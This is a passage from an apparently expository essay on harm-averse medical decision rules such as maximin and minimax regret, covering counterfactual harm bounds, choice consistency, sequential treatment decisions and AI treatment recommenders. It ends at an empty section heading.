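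When outcomes are only good or bad, requiring the quantile at q not to be negative caps the harm in each group. The quantile is negative exactly when the share harmed, h, is at least q, so the policy treats a group only if h is below q. Unlike the cap in the previous methods, this one doesn't let low harm in one group offset higher harm in another.

With graded outcomes, the quantile depends on the coupling, as harm does, so the data usually give only a range for it. In the earlier normal example, both standard deviations are 1 and the average effect is 0.5. If the outcomes are jointly normal, the 25th percentile of the effect is 0.5 − 0.67s, where s is the standard deviation of the difference. It is positive only if the correlation between a patient's two outcomes is above about 0.73. Under joint normality, the median effect is 0.5 at any correlation, so targeting the median would avoid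 the problem, but a trial cannot check that assumption. Without it, the separate outcome distributions allow up to 80% of patients to be worse off, in which case the median effect is negative.

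## Whether the rules choose consistently

A harm-averse doctor can learn her rule from data and still choose inconsistently. Critics have described a doctor whose choices among three treatments form a cycle, and a gambler who insists on the deadlier of two guns. Both objections are to harm aversion itself and would arise even if the true harm were known. The maximin and minimax-regret rules add further problems.

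### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud designed their tuberculosis example to produce a cycle, adapting it from sets of dice in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. The doctor compares two treatments at a time and switches whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. In the table, six patients represent the whole population, with outcomes matched by rank on the scale from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure).

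| Patient | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps patients 1, 4, 5 and 6 and hurts patients 2 and 3. Switching from strong to weak antibiotics helps patients 1, 2, 3 and 6 and hurts patients 4 and 5. Switching from weak antibiotics back to no treatment helps patients 2 to 5 and hurts patients 1 and 6. Each switch helps four patients and hurts two, but after all three switches every patient is back on no treatment.

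The cycle doesn't depend on matching ranks, because under any coupling each switch helps at least half of the patients and so meets the doctor's condition for switching.

Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to counting patients, which gives a patient saved from death the same weight as one spared some side effects. They recommend comparing average utilities, which cannot produce a cycle, though the ranking then depends on the scale. All three treatments average 3.5 on the scale from 1 to 6, but other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order can produce any ranking of the treatments.

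Harm-penalized utility avoids the cycle because it measures the size of each loss and compares every option with the same default. If the default is no treatment, the maximin scores are 3.5 for no treatment, 3.5 − 5λ/6 for weak antibiotics and 3.5 − λ for strong ones. Each option has a single score, so the options can always be ranked.

The order still depends on the scale. One of Sawant and Stensrud's alternatives gives the six outcomes the values 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, so that a cure is worth much more than any form of the disease. The averages are then 4.17 for no treatment, 5 for weak antibiotics and 6 for strong ones. The largest possible harm of strong antibiotics is still 1, because at worst half of patients drop from 5 to 3. A maximin doctor therefore prescribes strong antibiotics for λ up to 1.83.

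### When the default moves with the patient

The cycle cannot return even if each new treatment becomes the standard for the next comparison, because what a patient loses by going from A to C is at most what she loses from A to B plus what she loses from B to C. The largest possible harm of the direct switch is therefore at most the sum of the largest possible harms of the two steps.

Average effects, by contrast, add up exactly. If a maximin doctor accepts both steps, each average effect is at least λ times that step's largest harm. Their sum is then at least λ times the largest harm of the direct switch, so she accepts that too. Around a full circle the average effects sum to zero, so she could complete it only if no step could harm anyone, which means all the options have the same certain outcome. The minimax-regret rule without a lottery has the same property for two options at a time,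 because the smallest possible harms also obey the inequality.

The moving default can also leave a doctor stuck on a worse drug. Suppose λ = 1 and three drugs have survival rates of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.65. A doctor whose standard drug is the first one switches directly to the third, which more than doubles survival. But she refuses to go from the first to the second or from the second to the third, since neither step doubles survival or halves deaths. If the second drug were already her standard, her patients would stay on it. So a medical system that improves by small steps may never reach a treatment it would have adopted in one jump.

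### The deadlier gun

The player in *Russian roulette* keeps a gun that kills with probability 1/6 when she could switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil give a gain half the weight of an equal loss, which corresponds to λ = 1. If the spins are independent, switching saves her with probability 6/42 and causes her death with probability 5/42, so its value is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21 and she doesn't switch.

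Under maximin, which needs only the survival rates, she refuses the safer gun whenever λ is above (1/42)/(1/7) = 1/6. Minimax regret raises this threshold to 1/3. If lotteries are allowed, minimax regret at λ = 1 would give the safer gun to one player in six, which is almost as absurd as giving it to none.

Gelman and Mikhaeil then use the same numbers in a different story. A snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. In this story, switching kills particular people whom the old antidote would have saved, and Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that a harm-averse doctor might stay with the old one.

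A maximin doctor can't treat the two cases differently, because their survival rates are identical. The cases differ in whether the same person could have a different outcome if we repeated the treatment, and an ordinary trial treats each person only once. Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, which models a person's outcome with each gun as random, therefore requires knowledge that the trial doesn't supply. The analyst sometimes has that knowledge, as with the revolver, because we know how it works.

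*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, by Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, identifies other difficulties with the remedy. A table of utilities for the four patient types doesn't determine the utility of a pair of survival *probabilities*, because several formulas agree with the table. One compares the two probabilities and recommends the safer gun. Another multiplies them, as if the outcomes were independent, and reproduces the −1/21. The paper also proves that, with two options and under mild conditions, the remedy always gives the same recommendation as some ordinary utility. The asymmetry between killing and failing to save, which Gelman and Mikhaeil wanted to preserve, then has no effect on the choice.

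### What the axioms require

Gelman and Mikhaeil object more broadly that counterfactual utilities violate the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives expected utility from four axioms about preferences over lotteries. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Independence requires that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after we mix both with a third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity rules out jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly.

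They illustrate the complaint with money. Option A pays $100 with probability 0.6. Option B pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a second lottery, which pays $100 with probability 0.2. Overall, both options pay $100 with probability 0.6. But someone who deducts 10% for uncertainty at every stage values A at 0.54 and B at 0.531, because the deduction applies twice to the second lottery. The harm-averse doctor does something similar when she prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2, although both have a survival rate of 0.8.

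Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply that the complaint applies the axioms to the wrong space of lotteries. They define preferences over distributions of the decision together with all the potential outcomes, including those that never occur. Treatments 1 and 2 are then different lotteries, because one of them kills people who would have lived. Their first theorem is that preferences on this larger space satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximize the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

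Violations appear when we project these preferences onto realized outcomes alone, which discards part of what the person cares about. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki describe two such projections. In a menu-dependent projection, the person evaluates each option only against the others available, as Sawant and Stensrud's doctor does with each pair of treatments, so her choices can cycle. In a context-dependent projection, she evaluates every option against one fixed list, whether or not everything on it is available, as a doctor with a fixed default does. This rules out cycles.

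On the larger space, even the tuberculosis cycle disappears. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment and choosing weak antibiotics over strong ones belong to different decision problems, each with its own pair of potential outcomes, so the preferences never form a chain. This is formally correct, but it is little help to a doctor who has to choose from a fixed list of all three options.

The same reasoning can explain the Allais paradox. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the choices violate independence if only the money received matters. A utility that includes regret over the prize not won can produce both choices, and it satisfies independence on the larger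 space.

This reply leaves two questions open. One is whether the preferences are reasonable, since a player who keeps the deadlier gun violates none of the four axioms. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki answer with the bail example and argue that statisticians shouldn't prescribe utilities, which allows the player to have foolish preferences as long as they are consistent.

The other is worst-case choice. The theorem concerns expected utility when the joint distribution of potential outcomes is given, but the maximin doctor faces a range of joint distributions. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki briefly mention worst-case evaluation as one way to proceed when the data leave a range, and note that it can be conservative and may fail to produce a recommendation. Their defence of harm aversion therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the maximin and minimax-regret rules.

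### Hedging and the independence axiom

For a single trial and a fixed default action, the maximin rule satisfies the axioms. One causal model can give every alternative its largest possible harm at once, because the harm of one treatment relative to the default doesn't restrict the harm of another. The maximin doctor therefore chooses as if she believed that model and maximized expected utility. A lottery over treatments has the average of their scores, so she gains nothing by mixing them.

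This changes when the doctor knows something that links the harms. Take treatments 1 and 2 from the running example, with survival of 0.8 on either and 0.5 without treatment. Suppose pharmacologists discover that one kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have lived untreated, and that the other harms nobody, but can't tell which is which. With λ = 2, each treatment has a worst-case score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so she prefers no treatment, which scores 0.5, to either. But if she gives each treatment to a random half of patients, the harm is 0.1 whichever one is dangerous. The score is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she prefers this to no treatment.

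The independence axiom forbids this pattern. If giving no treatment is better than treatment 1 and better than treatment 2, it must be better than a coin toss between them. Maximin rules in general satisfy only a weaker axiom, which *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) attributes to Gilboa and Schmeidler. It requires a preference between two options to hold after both are mixed with a third only when the third has the same value in every model.

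Many people would agree with the doctor, because splitting the patients turns an unknown harm into a known one. But a single patient can't be split. Once the coin has selected treatment 1, the doctor faces a drug with a worst-case score of 0.4, and she would rather withhold it. The lottery is attractive only if she commits to following the coin.

### Regret depends on the menu

Minimax regret satisfies a version of independence in which every option on the menu is mixed with the same option. Its weakness is that its choice between two options can depend on a third that it doesn't choose. For example, the doctor who uses minimax regret with λ = 2 gives treatment 1 when it is the only treatment available, but gives neither when treatment 2 is available too.

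Because treatment 2 might be harmless, she measures the regret of no treatment and of treatment 1 from the same high value, so whichever of the two has the better worst case has the smaller regret. Adding any option with a high enough best case makes a regret doctor rank the other options as a maximin doctor would.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows more generally that if an option is best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. Someone who controls the menu, such as a drug company or a hospital's purchasing committee, could therefore steer a doctor who follows this rule by adding an option that she would not use. The paper also proves that any rule based on regrets has this defect unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios.

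Removing an option can also break a tie. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimizes regret is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the other two. Maximin expected utility never breaks ties this way, because its ranking of any two options doesn't depend on which others are available. This holds for a maximin doctor only while the default is fixed. If the standard drug leaves the market and another replaces it as the default, all her scores change.

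Economists call the violated principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Econometrics For Decision Making* recounts that Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and that Sen argued in 1993 that obeying such axioms is not by itself a sound test of a decision rule. Manski adds that the violation never leads minimax regret to pick a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than some other option in every state and worse in at least one. In the example, withholding both treatments is not dominated, because it is the best choice if both do their largest possible harm. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of the principle to identify ambiguity from a person's behaviour.

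These are good defences of the rule as a response to uncertainty, but a patient might still ask why she should be denied the first drug because a second has become available. The doctor could use the context-dependent approach and measure regret against a fixed list of treatments, including those the doctor cannot prescribe. Each treatment would then have one regret figure, and the ranking would change only when someone revised the list, not when the hospital's stock changed.

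### Plans that the doctor abandons

A doctor may also make a plan and then want to drop it after learning something new. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call a criterion dynamically consistent if the action that looked best in the plan still looks best after the data arrive. Their motivating example is a regulator who publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that satisfies every condition in it.

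For a maximin doctor who commits to a rule before the trial, never treating is an optimal plan, as in the policy-maker's example from Montiel Olea and colleagues. But if she then sees survival rise from 0.01 to 0.99, she will want to abandon that plan unless her λ is above 98. The harm rules avoid this inconsistency by taking the worst case only after m0 and m1 are known.

Lim and Park give a justification for this order. Their criteria suit a person who has beliefs about what results a study is likely to produce and who will use some other method, such as a worst-case evaluation, once she has the results. Someone who plans to apply the harm rule separately to each possible pair of survival rates fits this description. She needs no beliefs about how patients' potential outcomes are related, which nobody can observe.

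Reversals can still occur when the doctor learns a fact about a patient that the trial did not record. Suppose a drug raises survival from 0.1 to 0.4. A maximin doctor with λ = 1 gives it, since it scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and no treatment scores 0.1. Half of all patients have blood type O, which the trial did not record. Before prescribing, she asks for the patient's blood type.

If the answer is O, the trial is compatible with a model in which nobody with type O survives on the drug and 20% of them survive without it. In that model, 80% of the other patients would survive on the drug and none without it, so the averages match the trial's. The drug's worst-case score for this patient is therefore 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The worst-case score for withholding it is 0, since perhaps nobody with type O survives untreated, so she withholds the drug. The same argument applies to every other type, so she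 withholds the drug whatever the answer is, even though she would treat if she didn't ask.

The minimax-regret rule without a lottery is less prone to this, but produces the same reversal if λ is between 3 and 6. Cui describes a related paradox. When the data give only a range of possible values, a decision that ignores a person's characteristics can lead to a better outcome than one that uses them.

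Doctors avoid the problem by assuming that blood type is irrelevant unless they have a reason to think otherwise. This assumption is sensible, but it removes some of the models that the maximin rule was supposed to guard against. Every patient has some unrecorded trait, so a doctor who refuses to make any such assumption will never be able to apply a trial to anyone.

Lim and Park also suggest a way to check whether a rule's advice is still credible after the data arrive. When a minimax problem has an equilibrium, the rule makes the same choice as a Bayesian, someone who maximizes expected utility under a definite set of beliefs, and one can ask whether those beliefs are reasonable. In the running example, the maximin rule matches the belief that the drug certainly does its largest possible harm. The regret rule with a lottery matches a Bayesian who is indifferent between treating and not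 treating. If she considers only the smallest and the largest possible harm, she is indifferent only if she gives the largest a probability equal to the fraction of patients treated under the lottery, which is 75% at λ = 2 but 15% at λ = 10. A doctor who dislikes harm more must therefore think the largest harm is less likely. Lim and Park point out that such beliefs depend on the decision problem, and the harm example shows that they are not really anyone's opinion of the drug.

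### What information is worth

A maximin doctor can be worse off for asking a patient's blood type, but Rosenthal (2025) proves in *Prior-Free Blackwell* that one kind of information is reliably valuable to her. The decision-maker in his model sees the complete distribution of an experiment's results, discards every model that doesn't fit, and picks the action with the best worst case across the remaining models. He calls one experiment robustly more informative than another if it gives the decision-maker at least as high a worst-case payoff in every decision problem.

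Under the maximin rule, one experiment does at least as well as another in every decision problem exactly when it always leaves a subset of the models that the other leaves. This condition is sufficient because the lowest payoff over a smaller set of models cannot be below the lowest payoff over a larger one. Rosenthal shows that it is also necessary, since an experiment that leaves a model its rival rules out does worse in some decision problem.

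Recording a fact about patients during the trial therefore never lowers the maximin doctor's score. Suppose a drug raises survival from 0.1 to 0.3 in one half of the population and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the other. A trial that doesn't distinguish the halves shows a rise from 0.4 to 0.6, with a largest possible harm of 0.4. At λ = 1, the doctor withholds the drug, and her score is 0.4. If the trial does distinguish the halves, the largest possible harm is 0.1 in each. She then treats everyone, and her score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Recording which half each patient belongs to raises her score by 0.1, as much as saving one more patient in ten would.

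In the blood-type case, by contrast, she learned about one patient and nothing more about how the drug works. Her question changed from what the drug does to the population to what it does to people with type O, and the trial gave much less information about that. Rosenthal likewise contrasts his decision-maker, who sees a whole distribution, with those in earlier work who update on a single result.

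His theorem also gives a test of which experiments can help. An experiment cannot detect changes to the population that leave the distribution of its results the same. Experiment A is robustly more informative than experiment B if and only if B misses every change that A misses. For a randomized trial with two actions and binary outcomes, the only undetectable change is the swap from the argument about additive losses, which replaces two patients whom the drug doesn't affect with one it saves and one it kills, or the reverse. A second trial of the same two actions misses this swap too, so it doesn't help a doctor who already knows both survival rates exactly, however many patients it enrols.

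By the same test, noise of a known kind does no damage. If a hospital records one death in ten as a survival and knows that it does, it can recover the true survival rate s from the recorded rate r as s = (r − 0.1)/0.9. Under the classical ranking of experiments, introduced by David Blackwell in 1951, the error-prone records would be strictly less informative, because someone who sees only one record can't undo the error. In Rosenthal's ranking the two sets of records are equally good, assuming unlimited data. With a finite sample, the noise would widen the confidence intervals. But for a harm-averse doctor with a large trial, clean records matter less than recording facts that predict who would have survived anyway.

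## Decisions made in sequence

Doctors often treat the same patient several times, and each treatment changes the patient's condition before the next one. Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

### A harm penalty at every step

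Richens and colleagues extend harm-penalized utility to this setting in an appendix. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s as the reward it brings now plus the value of the states it leads to. They then subtract a penalty for harm at each step:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) − λ·h(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)].

The sum is over the possible next states s′. R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ under the agent's policy, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. For a patient who moved to s′ after action a, h(s, a, s′) is the expected loss of reward compared with the default action for state s. In medicine, standard treatment rules can supply a default for every state.

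An agent that knows only the transition probabilities and the rewards can use an upper limit on h instead. In each state, the formula that reverses ranks gives the largest expected harm, h_hi(s, a), as it does for a single decision, and the robust equation is

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] − λ·h_hi(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The penalty is now a fixed deduction for each state and action. The agent can then solve the problem by ordinary dynamic programming, which starts from the last step and works backwards.

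A version of the earlier guarantee follows. Always taking the default action causes no harm at any step, so that policy's score is its ordinary expected total reward. Any other policy the agent chooses must score at least as high, so its expected total reward exceeds the default policy's by at least λ times its total harm, with reward and harm discounted at the same rate.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same structure, but assumes one coupling instead of the worst case. The method subtracts β times an estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted data. In an example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Choosing surgery at the second step raises their total outcome from 29 to 30, but two of the four do worse than they would have on medication. The average gain is 0.25 per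 patient and the harm rate is 0.5, so the penalized policy chooses medication at the second step if β is above 0.5.

The analyst has to choose the correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes, and the paper recommends trying several values. If outcomes are normal with equal spread and the average effect is half a standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 implies that the treatment harms 31% of patients. Makarov's bounds allow up to 80%, so a robust version would deduct about 2.6 times as much at every step.

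### The default action and the default policy

"What would have happened by default" has one meaning for a single decision but becomes ambiguous when there are several. The agent could compare each action with the default action from the patient's current state, or the patient's whole course with the course she would have had under the default policy from the start. Richens and colleagues want to avoid learned policies that are overly harmful compared with the standard treatment the patient would have received, which suggests the second comparison, but their equation uses the first.

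The two can disagree. Suppose half of patients survive a disease untreated. A doctor can instead clear the patient's bone marrow in the first step and give a transplant in the second, after which 80% survive. Without the transplant, everyone whose marrow has been cleared dies. The only reward is 1, given at the end if the patient survives.

Clearing the marrow brings no reward or loss of its own, so the first step has no harm. In the second step, the transplant cannot harm a patient who would certainly die without it. If the guidelines instead make the transplant the default for cleared patients, its harm is zero by definition. The total step harm is zero either way, so a doctor using the robust equation treats at any λ. But some of the 20% who die might have lived if the doctor had never started. Compared with the default policy of doing nothing throughout, harm can be anywhere from 0 to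 0.2, as in the running example. A maximin doctor with λ = 2 who uses this comparison withholds the treatment, because 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 is less than 0.5.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose an infection always kills untreated patients. Patients given a drug in the first step all survive if they stay in hospital, which is their default, and 90% survive if the doctor sends them home early.

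| Plan | Harm compared with the default action at each step | Harm compared with the default policy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the marrow, then transplant | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Give the drug, then send the patient home early | 0.1 | 0 |

Most people would say that the early discharge harms the patients it kills, although nobody would have survived without the doctor. They would probably also count the transplant's victims as harmed. Neither default produces both judgments, so the analyst may want to calculate harm relative to each.

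Counting later outcomes in each step's harm would not solve the problem. If we compare clearing the marrow with doing nothing and assume that the doctor does nothing afterwards, clearing kills everyone who would have lived without it. Its harm is 0.5, even though the doctor intends to give the transplant.

Harm relative to the default policy is easy to bound for a given plan. The process determines the distribution of total reward under the plan and under the default policy, and the quantile formula then gives the bound. Finding the best plan is harder because this harm is not a sum of separate terms for each step. An agent using dynamic programming has to track pairs of states, one for where the patient is and one for where she would be under the default policy, so 1,000 states become a million pairs.

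### A new worst case at every step

The robust equation uses the worst coupling in each state separately. If couplings in different states are unrelated, this is no more cautious than the maximin rule, because a single causal model can combine the worst cases of all actions in all states.

The assumption becomes too pessimistic when the doctor knows that the same causal relationship holds at every step. Suppose a hospital rotates three antibiotics, with A as the default in the first week, B in the second and C in the third. Each works for half of patients. A doctor instead gives B, then C, then A. In any one week, her drug might fail exactly those patients for whom the default would have worked, so the largest possible harm is 0.5. The robust equation adds these weekly maximums to get a harm of 1.5 over three weeks.

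No single relationship among the three drugs allows this. A patient is harmed in the first week if A works for her and B does not, in the second if B works and C does not, and in the third if C works and A does not. Her response can change from "works" to "does not work" at most once in going from A to B to C and back to A. Total harm is therefore at most 1, and adding the separate worst cases overstates the penalty by half.

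If the doctor holds one causal model fixed across the weeks, she can no longer evaluate the third week by itself. The harm she should assume that week depends on the drugs she chose in the first two, so she has to search over whole plans and whole models together. Whether to hold one model fixed depends partly on computing time and partly on what she knows. If the bacteria change from week to week, the relationship among the drugs may change too, and a separate worst case for each week is appropriate.

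### Intervals around a path that has already happened

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, apply worst-case reasoning over causal models to a different problem. They take a path that an agent has already followed, such as one patient's course of treatment, and look for actions that would have led to a higher reward. Their method does not penalize harm in advance, and the resulting policy describes what would have been better on that path, not how to treat the next patient.

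The method first finds the range of each counterfactual transition probability. Let p be the probability of the transition that actually happened, and let P be the ordinary probability that a different action would lead to some state. Without further assumptions, the probability that it would have led there in this particular case is between

max(0, (P − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, P/p).

These are the one-step limits on harm in another form. In the running example, where p is 0.8 and P is 0.5, the probability that a patient who survived on the treatment would also have survived without it is between 0.375 and 0.625.

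The formulas replace a very large optimization. A causal model of the process assigns a probability to every function from states and actions to next states. A grid of 16 squares with four possible moves has 16⁶⁴ such functions, about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that the range for each state and action depends only on its own transition probabilities and those of the observed state and action.

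Together, the ranges for every step form an interval counterfactual decision process. To find a policy, the agent works backwards from the last step. For each action, it assigns as much probability as the intervals allow to the next states with the lowest value, then picks the action with the best worst-case value. Since the observed path has a known outcome, the policy tends to leave it only when another action guarantees something better. This gives the observed path the same advantage that the default has under the maximin harm rule.

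### Assumptions that remove the harm

Wide intervals compound over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Under counterfactual stability, a change of action can switch the outcome from the observed state to another only if it multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the observed outcome's probability under the new action cannot fall below its ordinary probability under that action, and the probability of an outcome that was possible but did not happen cannot rise above its ordinary probability.

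These assumptions may be reasonable for explaining a path, but stability would defeat the purpose of a harm-averse rule because, with two outcomes, it rules out all harm from any treatment that helps on average. In the running example, withholding the treatment multiplies the probability of death by 2.5 and the probability of survival by 0.625, so stability implies that a patient who died on the treatment would have died without it. Monotonicity alone is weaker. It limits that patient's chance of having survived untreated to 0.5, so the probability of harm is at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same limit as assuming that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are not negatively related.

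Lally and colleagues find that the assumptions narrow the intervals only a little. The average width falls from 0.646 to 0.552 in the most unpredictable of their test problems, and from 0.140 to 0.138 in a simulation of sepsis treatment. But the averages leave out every transition with an upper limit of zero, so they miss the transitions that stability excludes. The assumptions are optional, and a harm-averse agent would need the method's formulas for the case without them.

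Many researchers avoid intervals by assuming a single causal model, most often the Gumbel-max model. In this model, each possible next state has a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers stay the same when we change the action, so every counterfactual question has a single numerical answer.

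The Gumbel-max model satisfies stability, so with two outcomes, raising the probability of survival can only turn deaths into survivals. The model therefore assigns zero harm to both treatments in the running example. A harm-averse doctor who relied on it would give treatment 2 at any λ, even though one patient in ten dies on treatment 2 and would have lived without it.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

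The 2025 method assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, drop this assumption. They estimate a confidence interval for each transition probability from recorded paths, then widen the counterfactual intervals to cover every process within those limits and every causal model that fits such a process under the two assumptions. If the estimated intervals contain the true process with 90% probability, the counterfactual intervals contain the true counterfactual process with at least 90% probability.

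The wider set can include processes that match no single causal model. For example, an unknown transition probability might take one value at the second step and another at the fifth, though the real process has only one. Lally and colleagues accept the extra caution this causes because the wider set lets them compute the worst case one step at a time.

In one test, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid towards a goal with a reward of 100 and avoids a hazard with a reward of −100. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a random direction. The best policy has a true expected reward of 333. The table gives the average lower and upper limits on its counterfactual reward over 100 observed paths.

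| Source of the transition probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 recorded paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |

More data brings the limits closer to those in the first row, where a gap of 138 remains because the causal model is still unknown.

Lally and colleagues then compare three policies by their worst-case counterfactual reward across all causal models that fit the true process and satisfy the two assumptions. One uses the exact transition probabilities, another uses intervals estimated from 100,000 paths, and the third uses the same estimates with the Gumbel-max model.

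| Test problem | Exact | Estimated intervals | Estimated, with Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 chance of moving as chosen | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid, 0.4 chance of moving as chosen | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen lake with holes | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The exact policy maximizes the quantity in the table, so the comparison shows only how far the other policies fall short. Estimating the probabilities lowers that quantity only slightly, except in the aircraft problem, while assuming the wrong causal model lowers it much more. The Gumbel-max policy can do better than the exact policy in less adverse models, and in the 2025 experiments it did better on average at improving on a sepsis path that had ended badly.

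The 2026 method also finds the fewest actions the agent would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward. On one grid path that ended in the hazard, changing one action lets most counterfactual paths avoid the hazard, but none reaches the goal. Changing two actions lets over 60% reach it. Using the Gumbel-max model alone often underestimates how many changes are necessary, because an intervention then only has to work in that one model.

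## What the guarantee covers when an AI system decides

An AI system that recommends treatments would learn to predict how patients fare under each action, then apply a harm rule to its predictions. If it follows the maximin rule and departs from the default, benefit is at least 1 + λ times harm in every causal model that fits the outcome distributions. Its developers don't need to know which causal model is right, or even to have thought of it. But the guarantee assumes that the predicted distributions are correct, and even then the system may cause needless harm.

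### Needless harm among equally good drugs

In the running example with λ = 1, treatments 1 and 2 tie, so the system may give treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients, none of whom treatment 1 would have killed, and survival is no higher than with treatment 1. The guarantee still holds because treatment 2 also saves 40% of patients.

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent that maximizes it can take such an action. They prove in Theorem 2 that harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful when λ is positive and the agent knows the causal model. The agent would not choose a strictly harmful action because the alternative with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm would have a higher score.

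Theorem 4 applies to factual objectives, which average a score that depends only on the context, the action and the resulting outcome. It covers choices between a default and two alternatives, where the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of the others. Every factual objective becomes strictly harmful under some change in the outcome distributions, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The proof gives all three actions the same expected utility and builds two causal models with identical outcome distributions. Alternative 1 does more harm than alternative 2 in one model and less in the other. The objective has the same values in both models, so it ranks the alternatives wrongly in one of them.

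As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. One counterexample is a factual objective that awards one point for the default action and nothing for any other. An agent that maximizes it always takes the default, which has zero harm in every model. No action can have less harm, so this objective is never strictly harmful. The proof does not cover this case because it relies on comparing the alternatives with each other, or one alternative with a random mixture of the other and the default. These comparisons don't affect the choice of an agent that prefers the default to all of these options.

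The theorem still holds for agents that cannot choose the default, and for agents that sometimes choose another action over it when outcomes are uncertain. In the binary case, suppose an agent gives drug A when patients could live or die with or without the drug. If drug B is then changed so that its survival rate equals A's, the agent still prefers A to the default, so it gives either A or B. Whichever it gives, in some causal model that drug does its largest possible harm and the other drug does its smallest.

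This argument requires only that the agent's ranking depend on outcome distributions, so it also applies to the maximin and minimax-regret rules, although neither is a factual objective in the paper's sense. The paper's own proof would not cover a maximin agent, because that agent keeps the default when all three actions have the same expected utility. The maximin rule is certain to avoid a strictly harmful choice only if that choice is worse than the default. If the default's expected utility is at least as high as a drug's, then τ is zero or less, and the rule gives the drug only if it cannot harm anyone.

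Needless harm can occur without a tie. Suppose the survival rate is 0.81 with drug A, 0.80 with drug B and 0.5 without treatment. At λ = 1 the maximin system gives A. If A does its largest possible harm and B does none, A kills 19 of every 100 patients and yields only one more survivor per 100 than B. The choice still isn't strictly harmful under the definition, because A has the higher survival rate.

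### The same problem in a choice of dose

Richens and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They add noise to each patient's improvement, equal to a standard normal random number times (10 − 0.5 × dose), so that untreated patients vary a lot and patients on high doses vary little. The most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day, but an agent that penalizes variance chooses a lower one, about 16.7 mg if the penalty is very large. They report that, at every level of risk aversion, the agent's dose is less effective and more harmful than the 19.3 mg dose.

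Whether this is true depends on the coupling. Their harm formula assumes a single random number per patient, but the new noise term, as they write it, is separate from the random number that determines how well a patient responds to the drug. The table gives results for both couplings, in points on the symptom scale.

| Dose | Average improvement | Expected harm with a single random number | Expected harm with separate random numbers |
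|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 mg | 10.2 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 19.3 mg | 10.4 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In the model with a single random number, the lower dose is strictly harmful. In the model with separate ones, it does less harm than the higher dose, and a doctor with λ above 0.5 who knew this would prefer it. A trial at each dose would find the same results under both models, because they agree on every outcome distribution. So the example doesn't quite show what Richens and colleagues wanted, but it illustrates their proof well, since the two models still disagree about which dose is more harmful.

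A maximin agent has to treat both models alike. The largest possible harm of the 19.3 mg dose is about 1.85 points even without counting measurement noise, so the agent refuses the drug at every dose when λ is 10.

### What the guarantee adds

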